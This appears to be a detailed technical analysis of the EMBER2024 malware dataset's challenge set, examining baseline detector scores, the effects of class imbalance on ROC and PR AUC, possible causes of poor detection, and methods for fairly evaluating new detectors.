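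EMBER2024 does not include the original files. Researchers who want to test a detector that reads raw bytes, such as MalConv, need VirusTotal access to download them. The dataset's download page, Hugging Face's *EMBER2024 Dataset*, describes a later supplement with the raw bytes and machine instructions of 16.4 million functions from the malicious files. These functions are only parts of programs, so they can't replace the complete files in such a test.

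People without VirusTotal access also can't fully check how a file got into the challenge set. The file's record gives the share of engines that detected it in the latest scan, but doesn't name those engines or include the first-day report.

Joyce and colleagues also released the collection code and a list of engines that they consider related. Anyone with VirusTotal access could use the code to build a newer challenge set, although they would have to wait about three months for the second query. The result would differ slightly from EMBER2024. The public version of the code reduces the number of near-duplicates, according to its documentation, Docs.rs' *VTPipeline*, whereas Joyce and colleagues removed every near-duplicate that they found within a week.

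## 2025: how the baseline detectors scored on the challenge set

Joyce and colleagues released 14 models with EMBER2024. Six identify malware families or predict tags such as a file's behavior. The other eight detect malware, and the researchers tested each one on ordinary malware and then on the challenge set. All eight did worse on the challenge set, but it is harder to say how much worse, because malware makes up half of the files in the ordinary test and about 2% of those in the challenge test.

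### The detectors and the two tests

One detector, called the general detector below, learned from the whole training set, a second from all the Windows files, and the other six from one file format each. All eight are boosted trees made with LightGBM. Each detector has 500 trees, and each tree has up to 64 end points with at least 100 training files behind each. These detectors are much larger than the first EMBER baseline. Joyce and colleagues copied the settings from SOREL-20M's baseline and did no tuning, to leave other researchers room for improvement. The scores therefore show what a basic detector can do with these features, and a better one may exist.

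On the ordinary test set, the general detector caught 94.48% of the malware at an FPR of 1%, while EMBER2017's baseline had caught 98.2% at the same FPR. The general detector missed about 16,700 malicious files, more than two and a half times the size of the challenge set, so the ordinary test set also contains plenty of difficult malware.

The challenge set contains no benign files, which are needed to calculate FPR, precision and both AUCs. Joyce and colleagues therefore combined its 6,315 malicious files with the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test set. To score detectors on a single format, they used only the benign files of that format. For example, they combined the 805 challenge PDFs with 6,000 benign PDFs.

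Both tests use the same benign files, so a threshold that produces 3,030 false alarms in one produces the same 3,030 in the other. Any change in ROC AUC must therefore come from the malware. PR AUC can also fall because the challenge test has far fewer malicious files for the same number of benign ones.

### The scores

The general detector's ROC AUC fell from 0.9969 on the ordinary test to 0.9542 on the challenge test, and its PR AUC fell from 0.9971 to 0.5722. The ROC AUCs mean that it scored a random benign file above a random malicious one about 31 times in 10,000 on the ordinary test and 458 times in 10,000 on the challenge test.

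These are the scores of the detectors that trained on only one part of the dataset, each tested on the same part:

| Trained and tested on | ROC AUC, ordinary | ROC AUC, challenge | PR AUC, ordinary | PR AUC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Windows files | 0.9982 | 0.9661 | 0.9983 | 0.6354 |
| 32-bit Windows | 0.9984 | 0.9689 | 0.9986 | 0.6646 |
| 64-bit Windows | 0.9989 | 0.9503 | 0.9990 | 0.4651 |
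| .NET | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 0.9981 | 0.8539 |
| Android | 0.9868 | 0.9101 | 0.9877 | 0.2374 |
| Linux | 0.9933 | 0.9311 | 0.9933 | 0.6008 |
| PDF | 0.9912 | 0.9066 | 0.9933 | 0.7841 |

And these are the general detector's scores on the same groups of files:

| General detector, tested on | ROC AUC, ordinary | ROC AUC, challenge | PR AUC, ordinary | PR AUC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Windows files | 0.9982 | 0.9643 | 0.9983 | 0.6250 |
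| 32-bit Windows | 0.9981 | 0.9662 | 0.9983 | 0.6526 |
| 64-bit Windows | 0.9983 | 0.9424 | 0.9985 | 0.3214 |
| .NET | 0.9968 | 0.9773 | 0.9968 | 0.7940 |
| Android | 0.9726 | 0.8700 | 0.9737 | 0.7644 |
| Linux | 0.9887 | 0.8975 | 0.9902 | 0.5200 |
| PDF | 0.9878 | 0.7804 | 0.9901 | 0.6145 |

Specialized detectors outperformed the general detector on every format except Android, which is discussed below. The gain was small for Windows programs and large for PDFs, where ROC AUC on the challenge test rose from 0.7804 to 0.9066. Windows files make up 89% of the training set and PDFs only 2%, so the general detector's trees probably fit Windows programs first. The detector trained on all Windows files scored between the general and specialized detectors on each Windows format. Its challenge PR AUCs were 0.6540 for 32-bit programs, 0.3509 for 64-bit programs and 0.8066 for .NET.

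Readers could easily mistake a PR AUC of 0.5722 for a detection rate of 57%. Košťál and Jureček, for example, report the 94.48% and then say that performance drops substantially on the challenge set, which could leave readers thinking that both results use the same measure. Joyce and colleagues did not publish a TPR for the challenge set at any FPR.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

In the ordinary test there is one benign file for every malicious one. In the challenge test there are 48, which makes the prevalence 6,315 out of 309,315, or 2.04%. Suppose that the challenge malware were no harder than ordinary malware, so that the general detector still caught 94.48% of it at an FPR of 1%:

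- In the ordinary test, the detector raises about 286,300 correct alarms and 3,030 false ones, a precision of 99%.
- In the challenge test, it would raise about 5,970 correct alarms and the same 3,030 false ones, a precision of 66%.

So a third of the alarms would be false even though the detector worked exactly as well as before. But that is at a single threshold, and PR AUC is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms, so the change in prevalence lowers precision less.

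It is possible to work out a limit on the damage to the whole average. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) points out that recall does not depend on the share of malicious files, so the precision at any given recall can be recalculated for a different share. If a detector has precision A on a balanced test, then on a test with k benign files for every malicious one it has precision

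A / (A + k(1 − A))

Putting the ordinary PR AUC of 0.9971 into this formula, with k = 48, gives 0.88. The formula strictly applies to the precision at each recall, not to the average. But its graph curves upward for k above 1, so the average of the converted precisions can't be lower than the converted average. Ordinary malware at a prevalence of 2.04% would therefore have a PR AUC of at least 0.88. Lower prevalence alone accounts for at most 0.12 of the reported fall of 0.42, so the challenge malware must be harder for this detector.

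It would be wrong to conclude that prevalence explains a fixed share of the fall, such as 12 points out of 42, because the two effects multiply each other. A simple model shows how. Assume that the scores of benign and malicious files, suitably rescaled, follow two bell curves of equal width whose centers are a distance d apart. Then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(ROC AUC)

and at any threshold t, measured from the center of the benign curve, TPR = Φ(d − t) and FPR = Φ(−t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reported ROC AUCs give a d of 3.87 for ordinary malware and 2.39 for challenge malware. For ordinary malware, the model predicts a TPR of 94% at an FPR of 1%, very close to the real 94.48%. These are the PR AUCs that Joyce and colleagues reported, with the model's estimates for the two combinations that they did not test:

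| | 50% malicious | 2.04% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malware | 0.9971 (reported) | about 0.94 |
| Challenge malware | about 0.96 | 0.5722 (reported) |

The model predicts 0.54 where the reported value is 0.5722, so it is roughly right there as well. Changing only the prevalence lowers the PR AUC by about 0.06, and changing only the malware lowers it by about 0.04, but changing both lowers it by 0.42. The detector can catch the harder files only at a threshold low enough to flag many benign files too, and with 48 benign files for each malicious one, those false alarms outnumber the correct ones. If Joyce and colleagues had been able to collect 303,000 challenge files, they might have reported a PR AUC of about 0.96 for the same detector on the same kind of malware.

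The model also gives a rough estimate of the missing detection rate, predicting that the general detector catches about 52% of the challenge malware at an FPR of 1%. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, so the true rate may differ. A fall from 94% to about half would be a serious loss, but not a total failure. Joyce and colleagues write that they identified malware that can "reliably bypass detection", but a ROC AUC of 0.9542 means that a challenge file scores higher, on average, than 95% of benign files.

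The challenge test has one malicious file to 48 benign ones, which is more realistic than the ordinary test's ratio, though not by design. Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to test detectors on EMBER2024 at several ratios, including one to 55, which an earlier study described as close to the rate on company computers. But that rate counts all malware, and the challenge set contains only the small part that every engine missed at first. If engines initially miss 1% of malware, benign files would outnumber those missed files by about 5,500 to one.

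### Prevalence differs between formats

Joyce and colleagues call Android apps and 64-bit Windows programs particularly difficult because the detectors for those formats had the lowest PR AUCs, 0.2374 and 0.4651. Those two formats also have the lowest prevalence in the challenge test. The table below gives each format's prevalence and the precision a detector would have on it with a TPR of 94.48% and an FPR of 1%. The last column gives the range each specialized detector's PR AUC would fall in if every format had a prevalence of 2.04%, calculated with the same conversion formula as before.

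| Format | Malicious | Benign | Prevalence | Precision at 94.48% TPR, 1% FPR | PR AUC at 2.04% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Windows | 3,225 | 180,000 | 1.8% | 63% | 0.66–0.70 |
| 64-bit Windows | 814 | 60,000 | 1.3% | 56% | 0.47–0.57 |
| .NET | 805 | 30,000 | 2.6% | 72% | 0.82–0.85 |
| Android | 256 | 24,000 | 1.1% | 50% | 0.24–0.38 |
| Linux | 386 | 3,000 | 11.4% | 92% | 0.20–0.60 |
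| PDF | 805 | 6,000 | 11.8% | 93% | 0.36–0.78 |

A detector with the same TPR and FPR on Android apps and PDFs would have a precision of 50% on the apps and 93% on the PDFs. Brabec and colleagues warn against comparing precision-recall curves from teams whose test samples have different class ratios. The same problem arises here when comparing rows within a single table.

Part of the ranking stays the same after the conversion. The .NET detector is still the best, the detector for 32-bit Windows programs is ahead of those for 64-bit Windows programs and Linux, and Android is below 64-bit Windows. But the PDF detector, second by reported PR AUC, could be anywhere from second to fifth or so at equal prevalence, and Linux could be last. ROC AUC does not depend on prevalence, and by that measure PDFs were the hardest format for the specialized detectors (0.9066), followed by Android (0.9101).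 The 64-bit Windows programs have the third-highest ROC AUC, so their apparent difficulty is partly due to having 74 benign files for each malicious one.

### New families as a check

Joyce and colleagues also tested the general detector at low prevalence on malware families that were absent from the training set. They found 75 such families with at least ten files each in the ordinary test set, 2,709 files in total, and combined these with the same 303,000 benign files. Malware made up 0.89% of the files, less than half the share in the challenge test, and the PR AUC was 0.8992.

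Low prevalence alone does not explain the challenge set's PR AUC of 0.5722. Malware from new families had an even lower prevalence in its test, yet the detector scored higher on it. At the challenge test's prevalence of 2.04%, the PR AUC for new families would have been between 0.90 and 0.95. The challenge files are therefore much harder for this detector than files from families it has never seen, and being from a new family is not enough to make malware that hard to detect.

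Joyce and colleagues concluded from the same result that performance "clearly degrades" on new families, but the published figures don't establish this. The researchers compared a PR AUC of 0.8992 at a prevalence of 0.89% with one of 0.9971 at 50%. The bell-curve model predicts that the PR AUC on ordinary malware would also be about 0.90 at 0.89% prevalence, and the conversion formula, which assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed, allows it to be as low as 0.75. The difference in prevalence could therefore account for the whole fall.

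New families may still be harder to detect, as they clearly were in several months of BODMAS. A TPR or ROC AUC for the 2,709 files would show whether this is true for this detector. The test also covers only families that engines labeled and that had at least ten files in 12 weeks. About 16% of the malicious files in EMBER2024 have no family name, and some of those may be the most unfamiliar.

### What ROC AUC does and doesn't hide

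Joyce and colleagues wrongly blame class imbalance when they write that the ROC AUC scores on the challenge set "do not accurately reflect model performance due to class imbalance". As *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) explains, deleting a random half of the malicious files from a test lowers precision but leaves the ROC curve the same, apart from some extra noise. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion from simulations and a real case in biology in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, and call the contrary view a misinterpretation.

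The ROC AUCs are the best published evidence that the challenge malware is harder to detect. They fell in all 18 comparisons that Joyce and colleagues made, and differences in malware prevalence can't have caused any of those falls.

The researchers' practical concern is still justified, since ROC AUC depends little on performance at low false positive rates (FPRs). A detector that caught nothing at FPRs below 1% would lose at most 0.01 of its ROC AUC. In a recent example from Basciano and colleagues, two versions of their detector had nearly identical ROC AUCs of 0.9943 and 0.9946, but at an FPR of 0.1% the first caught 46.59% of the malware and the second 59.15%.

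PR AUC is worth reporting because it gives more weight to low false positive rates. But according to *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), it is often much lower than ROC AUC when prevalence is low, and its absolute value matters less than how it ranks competing models. A PR AUC of 0.5722 is therefore a good baseline for a new detector, as long as the detector is tested on the same malicious files and the same 303,000 benign ones.

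### Two results that don't fit

The paper gives two different ROC AUCs for the general detector on the ordinary test: 0.9949 where it describes the ROC curve and the TPR of 94.48%, and 0.9969 in the results table and later discussion. Both figures are for a LightGBM detector with the same settings, training set and test set. One may be a typing error, or the researchers may have trained the detector twice. The PR AUC of 0.9971 fits better with 0.9969, since the two measures are nearly equal in every other row of the table. The difference has little effect on the comparison with the challenge set, where ranking errors were about 15 times as common as on the ordinary test if 0.9969 is right, and nine times if 0.9949 is.

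The Android results are more puzzling. On the challenge test, the Android-only detector had a higher ROC AUC than the general detector (0.9101 against 0.8700) but a much lower PR AUC (0.2374 against 0.7644). Both detectors scored the same files, so a difference in the proportion of malware can't explain this.

*Resolving power* (2023) explains that the two measures can rank two detectors in opposite orders when the detectors' curves cross, and that PR AUC then favors the one that is better at low false positive rates. The general detector could have gotten both of its scores by ranking about three quarters of the 256 malicious apps above nearly every benign app and the rest more or less at random. The Android-only detector would have ranked most of the malicious apps fairly high but few of them at the very top.

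There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The specialized detector beat the general one by both measures in every other single-format comparison, including the one on ordinary Android malware. The bell-curve model predicts a PR AUC of 0.24 for the Android-only detector, almost exactly the reported 0.2374, but only 0.14 for the general detector. So if one of the reported scores is wrong, it may be the general detector's 0.7644. The model isn't accurate enough to prove an error, since it is off by about 0.25 for the general detector on PDFs, but here it is off by more than 0.6. *Resolving power* also describes precision-recall curves as imprecise for small, imbalanced samples. With only 256 files, small differences between Android scores are unreliable, but the sample size is unlikely to explain a gap this large between two detectors on the same apps.

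Anyone can check these figures without access to VirusTotal. Hugging Face's *EMBER2024 Classifiers* offers all 14 models for download but lists no scores. Ecosyste.ms reproduces the project's documentation, which includes a script for training a LightGBM detector and another for evaluating a detector on the ordinary test set and the challenge set. Running the released general and Android-only detectors on the Android files would show whether their curves cross and give the TPRs that the paper leaves out.

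## Possible explanations of the low scores

Joyce and colleagues write that their detectors struggle with the challenge set "just as AV products initially did", but they don't investigate why. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true. Malware writers may have designed the files to evade detection, or the files may belong to new or rare kinds of malware. The detector may have learned from its training labels to miss what antivirus engines miss. Some labels may be wrong. A low score may also have been almost inevitable because the researchers selected files that other detectors had missed.

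### Malware designed to evade detection

The detectors may score low on the challenge files because malware writers made those files to evade detection. Joyce and colleagues call the files "evasive", which implies this explanation. It is plausible because a malware writer who checks a program on VirusTotal and releases it only when no antivirus engine flags it would produce the kind of file in the challenge set.

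The selection rule can't confirm that deliberate evasion explains the low scores, and some evidence suggests that evasion alone isn't enough to make malware this hard to detect. One detector caught 86.5% of INFERNO's red-team malware at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%, while the rough estimate for the challenge set is about half. This comparison is loose because the two figures come from different detectors. But techniques that get a file past one detector often fail against another, as happened with the automatic generators, and nobody designed the challenge files to get past the EMBER2024 detector.

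EMBER2024's tags allow a partial check. Tags for a known packer appear on 99,235 files (about 6% of the malware), and tags for a known threat group appear on 16,170 (about 1%). Joyce and colleagues did not publish separate counts for the challenge set. Even if packing were more common there, the result would be hard to interpret, because the tags come from the engines' names for each threat, and engines that had trouble with a file may also have given it a vaguer name.

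### New or rare malware

Ordinary malware is repetitive. When Basciano and colleagues grouped the BODMAS malware by a hash of each file's executable sections and kept one file per group, they removed 79.8% of it. A detector can do well on such malware by recognizing slightly changed copies of its training files, but that doesn't help with a program that has no close relatives. Joyce and colleagues' classifier, which names a file's family, had an average recall of 68% when every file counted equally and 40% when every family did, so it did much worse on small families.

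The most direct evidence that the challenge files are new comes from Raff and Kapoor. They compared compile timestamps with the dates on which VirusTotal first saw the files, using only the challenge files that appeared after the training period:

| Windows files | Later challenge files | Ordinary test files |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 605 | 539,869 |
| Compiled within 30 days of first submission | 35.0% | 22.1% |
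| Within 90 days | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| Within 180 days | 55.9% | 29.7% |
| Median gap, in either direction | 127 days | 2,682 days |

For the later challenge files, the median gap between timestamp and first submission is much closer to the median for benign Windows files (204 days) than to the median for Windows malware in general (3,157 days). The 204-day and 3,157-day medians count a gap as negative when the timestamp is later than the first submission. Ignoring the sign could raise these medians but not lower them.

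Raff and Kapoor also trained boosted trees to predict when VirusTotal first received a file, without giving them the compile timestamp. The median error was 191 days on ordinary test files and 60 days on the later challenge files. The trees usually predicted too early a date, so the smaller error suggests that features other than the compile timestamp also look recent in the challenge files. However, those features included the dates of digital signatures. A neural network given the raw bytes had a slightly larger median error on the challenge files (244 days) than on the ordinary ones (216 days).

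The comparison of timestamps has several limits:

- The ordinary test files in the table are half benign and half malicious, so the 22% is not a figure for malware. The figure for malware alone is probably lower, given its much larger median gap.
- The 605 files are all Windows programs and make up less than a tenth of the challenge set.
- Malware writers can forge recent dates as well as old ones. Raff and Kapoor cite a public catalog that records timestamp tampering in more than 40 malware families.

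Large families may also distort the figures for ordinary malware. About 42% of the malicious Windows files in the ordinary test set have a timestamp that appears at least 1,000 times in the dataset. A few mass-produced families, or a few tools that always write the same date, could explain much of the eight-year median. The challenge files may therefore seem unusually recent only because few of them come from such families.

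A recent timestamp is also weak evidence that the malware is a new kind, because recompiling a five-year-old program gives it today's date. Concept drift after training can't explain the detector's failures on most of the challenge set either, because those files are no newer than the training data. The general detector also did much better on malware from families absent from its training set than on the challenge set, so novelty alone doesn't make a file this hard to detect, though being recent, rare and unrelated to anything in the training set might.

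Recent dates could also lower the scores more directly. In a pilot by Basciano and colleagues, the compile year alone separated malware from benign files with a ROC AUC of 0.83. They treated this as an artifact of how they had collected the files and removed the timestamp from their detectors' input. In EMBER2024, the malware and benign files come from the same weeks, but their typical timestamps still differ by years. If the detector learned that an old date suggests malware, a challenge file with a recent date would lack one of the usual signs of malware. Researchers could measure this effect by retraining the detector without the timestamp and the features calculated from it.

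### Blind spots inherited from the engines

The detector's training labels came only from antivirus engines, so it learned to separate files that the engines recognize within about a day from files that they still don't recognize at the re-scan. The challenge set consists of malware that the engines recognized later than that, but by the time of the re-scan.

The training data may even have taught the detector that malware missed at first by antivirus products is benign. Joyce and colleagues moved the correctly labeled examples of this malware into the challenge set, so most of those left in the training set are mislabeled as benign.

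Košťál and Jureček's experiments show that wrong labels could matter. They added altered malware to a detector's training data and labeled varying shares of it benign. On their family-labeled files, when they labeled 20% or more of the added malware benign, the detector missed more altered files than when it was trained without any altered malware. On the more varied type-labeled files, the detector still benefited from the added malware at 20%. In EMBER2024, nearly all the initially missed malware in the training data may be mislabeled. But the number of such files is unknown and may be too small to have any effect.

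On the other hand, the labels come from later scans, when the engines had information that was missing on the first day. An engine may miss a file only because its maker hasn't written a signature for it yet, and that wouldn't cause a detector that uses general features to miss it too. The general detector also scores the average challenge file above 95% of benign files, so it can't have completely inherited the engines' blind spots.

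### Wrong labels

If a false alarm spreads from one engine to another, the file will have no detections on the first day and several later, just like malware that every engine missed at first. Nobody has shown how often engines copy each other's verdicts, but Joyce and colleagues' requirement of five unrelated engines guards only against publicly known connections.

Work on language models gives another reason to suspect the labels. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took existing test sets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. Five people had labeled each question in two of these sets. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less those people had agreed about the remaining questions. Some of those questions may have been truly difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabeled.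 A rule that selects hard malware may also select files with doubtful labels.

A very low rate of false alarms would be enough to affect the challenge set. EMBER2024 has 1,616,000 benign files. If one in 2,500 files like these had received five false detections before the re-scan, that would be about 650 files, equal to a tenth of the challenge set.

The published scores limit how large the problem can be. Suppose a share w of the challenge files is really benign and the detector scores those files like any other benign file. Each has an even chance of outscoring a random benign file. If A is the ROC AUC on the real malware, the reported ROC AUC is

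(1 − w) × A + w × 0.5

If the real malware were no harder to detect than ordinary malware, its ROC AUC (A) would be 0.9969, and label errors in only 8.6% of files (w) would lower the result to the reported 0.9542. Label errors could therefore explain the whole fall in ROC AUC.

Mislabeled files can't also explain the low PR AUC. If 8.6% of the labels were wrong and the rest of the malware were no harder to detect than usual, the conversion formula for prevalence would give a PR AUC of at least 0.79, but Joyce and colleagues reported 0.5722. The detector must be giving lower scores to much of the set, not just to a small group of mislabeled files.

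By the same reasoning, w could be at most about 9%, or 580 files, even if the detector ranked all the real malware perfectly. This limit assumes that the mislabeled files look like typical benign ones. Programs that set off false alarms in five engines probably look more suspicious, so w could be higher. The limit is also higher for some formats, such as about 19% for the specialized PDF detector, which has a ROC AUC of 0.9066.

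The opposite error is to label malware as benign because the engines still miss it at the re-scan. A detector that catches such a file is marked as raising a false alarm. Suppose that 300 of the 303,000 benign test files are really malware and a detector flags half of them. At an FPR of 1%, 150 of its 3,030 recorded false alarms, or about 5%, are correct detections. If it still flags those 150 files at an FPR of 0.1%, they make up about half of its 303 recorded false alarms. The better a detector is at finding malware that engines overlook, the more these errors lower its score, especially at the low FPRs that matter in practice.

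These errors don't explain why ROC AUC is lower on the challenge set, because both tests use the same benign files. But they may lower PR AUC more in the challenge test than in the ordinary one, because malware makes up a smaller share of the files in the challenge test.

### A test made from other detectors' failures

Researchers in other fields have also made hard tests out of models' mistakes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the ImageNet-A test set by collecting real photographs and deleting those that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, got right, which left 7,500. Classifiers that had played no part in the selection also did badly on them. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) asked people to write sentence pairs that a language model would misjudge, in three rounds, and trained a new model after each.

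Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that such tests guarantee low scores for current models but do not necessarily measure the abilities researchers care about. A model may fail because the test targets its particular weaknesses, and another model with different weaknesses may then appear better than it is.

Phang and colleagues tried 18 language models, first as the filter and then as the model under test. Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model, not only the one that did the filtering. On one test where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none exceeded 45% after the strongest model filtered it. But the models' ranking depended on the filter, and a model from the same base as the filter nearly always fell several places and never rose. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI,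 the model that the writers had tried to fool scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that helped to create it.

The EMBER2024 detector was not used to select the challenge set, but it may resemble some of the engines that were, since some of them use machine learning on static features. Even a loose resemblance could explain the whole fall in ROC AUC from 0.9969 to 0.9542. If the engines' overall difficulty with a file and the detector's score both follow bell curves, and the engines initially miss the hardest 1% of malware, a correlation of about 0.6 between the two would be enough. The correlation might come from the files themselves, for example because they contain little evidence of what they do, or from similar methods and training data. In either case, the selection would lower the ROC AUC even if nobody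 had designed the files to evade detection.

Selecting malware with about 70 antivirus engines has an advantage over selecting it with one model. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different models might be less unfair to any single one, although they didn't test this and thought doubtful labels would remain a problem. For similar reasons, Patel and colleagues chose malware families using a detector unlike the one they most wanted to test.

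Some comparisons on the challenge set are still unfair. The set contains only files that every engine running on VirusTotal in 2023 and 2024 missed at first. A new detector that catches half the set isn't necessarily better than those engines, because the set excludes malware that they caught and it might miss. The set may also favor detectors that work very differently from the engines, because those detectors' weaknesses had little influence on which files were selected. This might explain part of the lead if a detector that runs each file scored higher than one that only reads it.

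### Is this adversarial robustness?

If adversarial robustness means resisting files altered to fool a particular detector, the EMBER2024 detector is fairly robust, since Košťál and Jureček's generators had relatively little success against it. But it probably misses about half of the challenge set at an FPR of 1%, so a detector can resist most automatic alteration and still do badly on initially missed malware.

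A detector can score low on malware that antivirus products first missed because those files may never have contained much evidence it could use. A generator, by contrast, starts with malware that the detector recognizes and has to keep the program working, so much of the original evidence may remain.

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) measured a similar difference between two kinds of robustness in *EXE-Bench*. They trained 30 Windows malware detectors on files from the first EMBER dataset and scored each from 0 to 1 on performance over time, using its average F1 on files dated from 2019 to 2022. A second score measured how much malware each detector still caught as automatic attacks changed more and more of each file.

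Across all 30 detectors, the rank correlation between scores on later files and scores against altered files is about 0.5, so detectors that are good at one tend to be good at the other, with large exceptions. Boosted trees on EMBER features were best at both, with 0.78 on later files and 0.80 against altered ones. NGramConv, a small neural network that reads raw bytes, came second on later files with 0.70 but scored only 0.06 against altered ones. The true relationship is uncertain because many of the detectors are variants of the same few networks. Ponte and colleagues also suspect that one network resisted alteration partly because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, and much of the added material lay beyond that point. Their later files were ordinary malware and benign software, so these results concern concept drift. The relationship between resisting alteration and detecting initially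 missed malware could be weaker or stronger.

Image classifiers behave similarly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes often differed from robustness to natural differences between images, although resistance to adversarial changes sometimes helped with both.

Improving one kind of robustness may harm another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studied detectors that adapt each month to new malware. One of them resisted automatic changes to program files surprisingly well without any added defense. Training it on altered files made it only slightly more resistant and severely reduced its detection of unaltered malware. A developer who trained a detector on altered files as a substitute for malware that antivirus products first missed could therefore make the detector worse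 at finding such malware.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The experiment has to start with the labels, because wrong labels would distort every later result. Researchers could have VirusTotal scan all 6,315 files again. Antivirus companies have probably corrected many of their false alarms by now, so a file that has lost most of its detections may be mislabeled. Malware analysts could then examine a random sample of 300 files by hand. If 10% of the sample were benign, the share in the full set would probably be within about three and a half percentage points of that figure. The analysts could also record whether each malicious file contains deliberate concealment and whether it is related to a known family. A similar sample of ordinary malware would show whether concealment is unusually common in the challenge set.

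The researchers could test the effect of newness and rarity by matching each confirmed challenge file with an ordinary malicious file of the same format and from the same week. The paired files should also have similar gaps between compile timestamp and first submission, and be about equally similar to their nearest relatives in the training set. If the detector gave both groups similar scores, newness and rarity would explain most of the difficulty. A large difference would suggest another cause.

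Researchers could measure how much the missing training examples matter by retraining the detector. The Windows part of the challenge set has 4,263 files from the training period and 605 later ones. After removing earlier files that closely resemble later ones, researchers could add the rest to one detector's training data and an equal number of additional ordinary malicious files from the same weeks to another's, then test both on the 605 later files. If the first detector did much better, the features must contain enough evidence to recognize this malware, and the original detector was weak because its training data left such files out. If the two did about equally well, the features may contain too little evidence, or the challenge files may have too little in common with each other. The added files would make up less than 0.4% of the malicious training data, but that may be enough, since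 correctly labeled altered files generally helped in Košťál and Jureček's experiments even at 0.1% of the training data.

The effect of selection is harder to isolate, because doing so requires each engine's verdict from the first day, which EMBER2024 doesn't include. Researchers could collect new data, divide the engines into two groups with related engines kept together, and select the malware that every engine in the first group missed. They could then measure how many of those files were caught on the first day by the second group and by a learned detector trained only on files available by then. If all these detectors did much worse than on ordinary malware, the files would be hard for detectors in general. If the drop was largest for detectors that resemble the first group, the selection itself would explain part of the low score.

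## How to test a new detector on the challenge set, and what newer detectors have shown

Joyce and colleagues published AUCs for the challenge set but no detection rates. Anyone with a new detector can use the same files to measure how much of the malware it catches at false positive rates that users would accept. A fair measurement requires some care with the threshold, the dates of the files and the groups that contain few files.

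### Choosing the threshold

EMBER2024 has no validation set, so the researcher has to take one from the training set. The last four of the training set's 52 weeks can serve this purpose, and they contain 101,000 benign files. After training the detector on the other 48 weeks, the researcher chooses one threshold that flags 1,010 of these benign files, a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, and another that flags 101, an FPR of 0.1%. The researcher then uses the same two thresholds for every test.

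On the 303,000 benign test files, the FPR will differ a little from the target. The researcher should report the actual figure, because a detector with a slightly higher FPR could easily be mistaken for a better one. A small difference matters much more for the challenge set than for ordinary malware. S1Mal, described below, had an actual FPR of 1.45% at a threshold meant to give 1%. Under the bell-curve model of EMBER2024's general detector, the same increase in FPR would raise that detector's TPR from about 94% to 95% on ordinary malware, but from 52% to 58% on the challenge set.

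The released detectors trained on all 52 weeks, so the last four of those weeks are unsuitable for setting their thresholds. A detector tends to give lower scores to benign files it trained on than to new ones, so the threshold would be too low and cause too many false alarms in the test. The researcher can either retrain the baseline on 48 weeks with the published code, or set the released baseline's thresholds on benign files from the first four test weeks and test on the last eight.

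At each threshold, the researcher measures the TPR on ordinary malware and on the challenge set. Both measurements use the same benign files and threshold, so any gap between the TPRs comes from the malware and not from prevalence.

The researcher should also decide in advance how to count files that the detector can't process. Basciano and colleagues left out 1,001 files, 971 of them benign, because one of their analysis tools produced no record of them. A real product would still have to block or allow such files. Counting them as not flagged is a simple rule that doesn't inflate the detector's TPR.

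### Separating files by date

EMBER2024 includes the date VirusTotal first received each file, so testers can easily pick out the challenge files that are newer than the training data. Raff and Kapoor did this in their study of file dates. Their results tables include only the 605 newer Windows files, and the older ones appear only in graphs that mark where the training period ends.

The 605 files also come from the same 12 weeks as the benign test files. Other challenge files can be up to 14 months older, which breaks *TESSERACT*'s rule that both classes must come from the same period. A detector might then tell malicious from benign files partly by their age.

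A researcher who wants more than 605 later files could train on less of the dataset, for example by using the first 22 weeks for training, the next four for validation and the remaining 38 for testing. The test set would then have roughly 2,700 Windows challenge files and 959,500 benign files, all newer than the training data. However, the detector would have less than half the usual training data, and its scores would not be comparable with the published ones.

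### How precise the results can be

If a detector catches a share p of n malicious files, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin is largest when p is 50%, which is close to the estimated TPR on the challenge set at an FPR of 1%. The table gives that margin, in percentage points, and the number of false alarms that each FPR allows on the benign test files:

| Files | Challenge files | Margin at 50% TPR | False alarms at 1% FPR | False alarms at 0.1% FPR |
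|---|---|---|---|---|
| All formats | 6,315 | 1.2 | 3,030 | 303 |
| 32-bit Windows | 3,225 | 1.7 | 1,800 | 180 |
| 64-bit Windows | 814 | 3.4 | 600 | 60 |
| .NET | 805 | 3.5 | 300 | 30 |
| Android | 256 | 6.1 | 240 | 24 |
| Linux | 386 | 5.0 | 30 | 3 |
| PDF | 805 | 3.5 | 60 | 6 |
| Windows, after training | 605 | 4.0 | 2,700 | 270 |

For PDFs and Linux programs, the shortage of benign files is a bigger problem than the shortage of malware. A detector that raises six false alarms on 6,000 benign PDFs could have a true FPR from about 0.04% to 0.2%. Three false alarms on 3,000 benign Linux programs are consistent with a true FPR from 0.02% to 0.3%. The validation weeks have only 2,000 benign PDFs and 1,000 benign Linux programs, so a threshold for a 0.1% FPR would depend on two PDFs or one Linux program. Neither format meets Nguyen and colleagues' minimum of 100 expected false alarms, even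 at a 1% FPR. At 0.1%, 32-bit Windows is the only single format that meets it.

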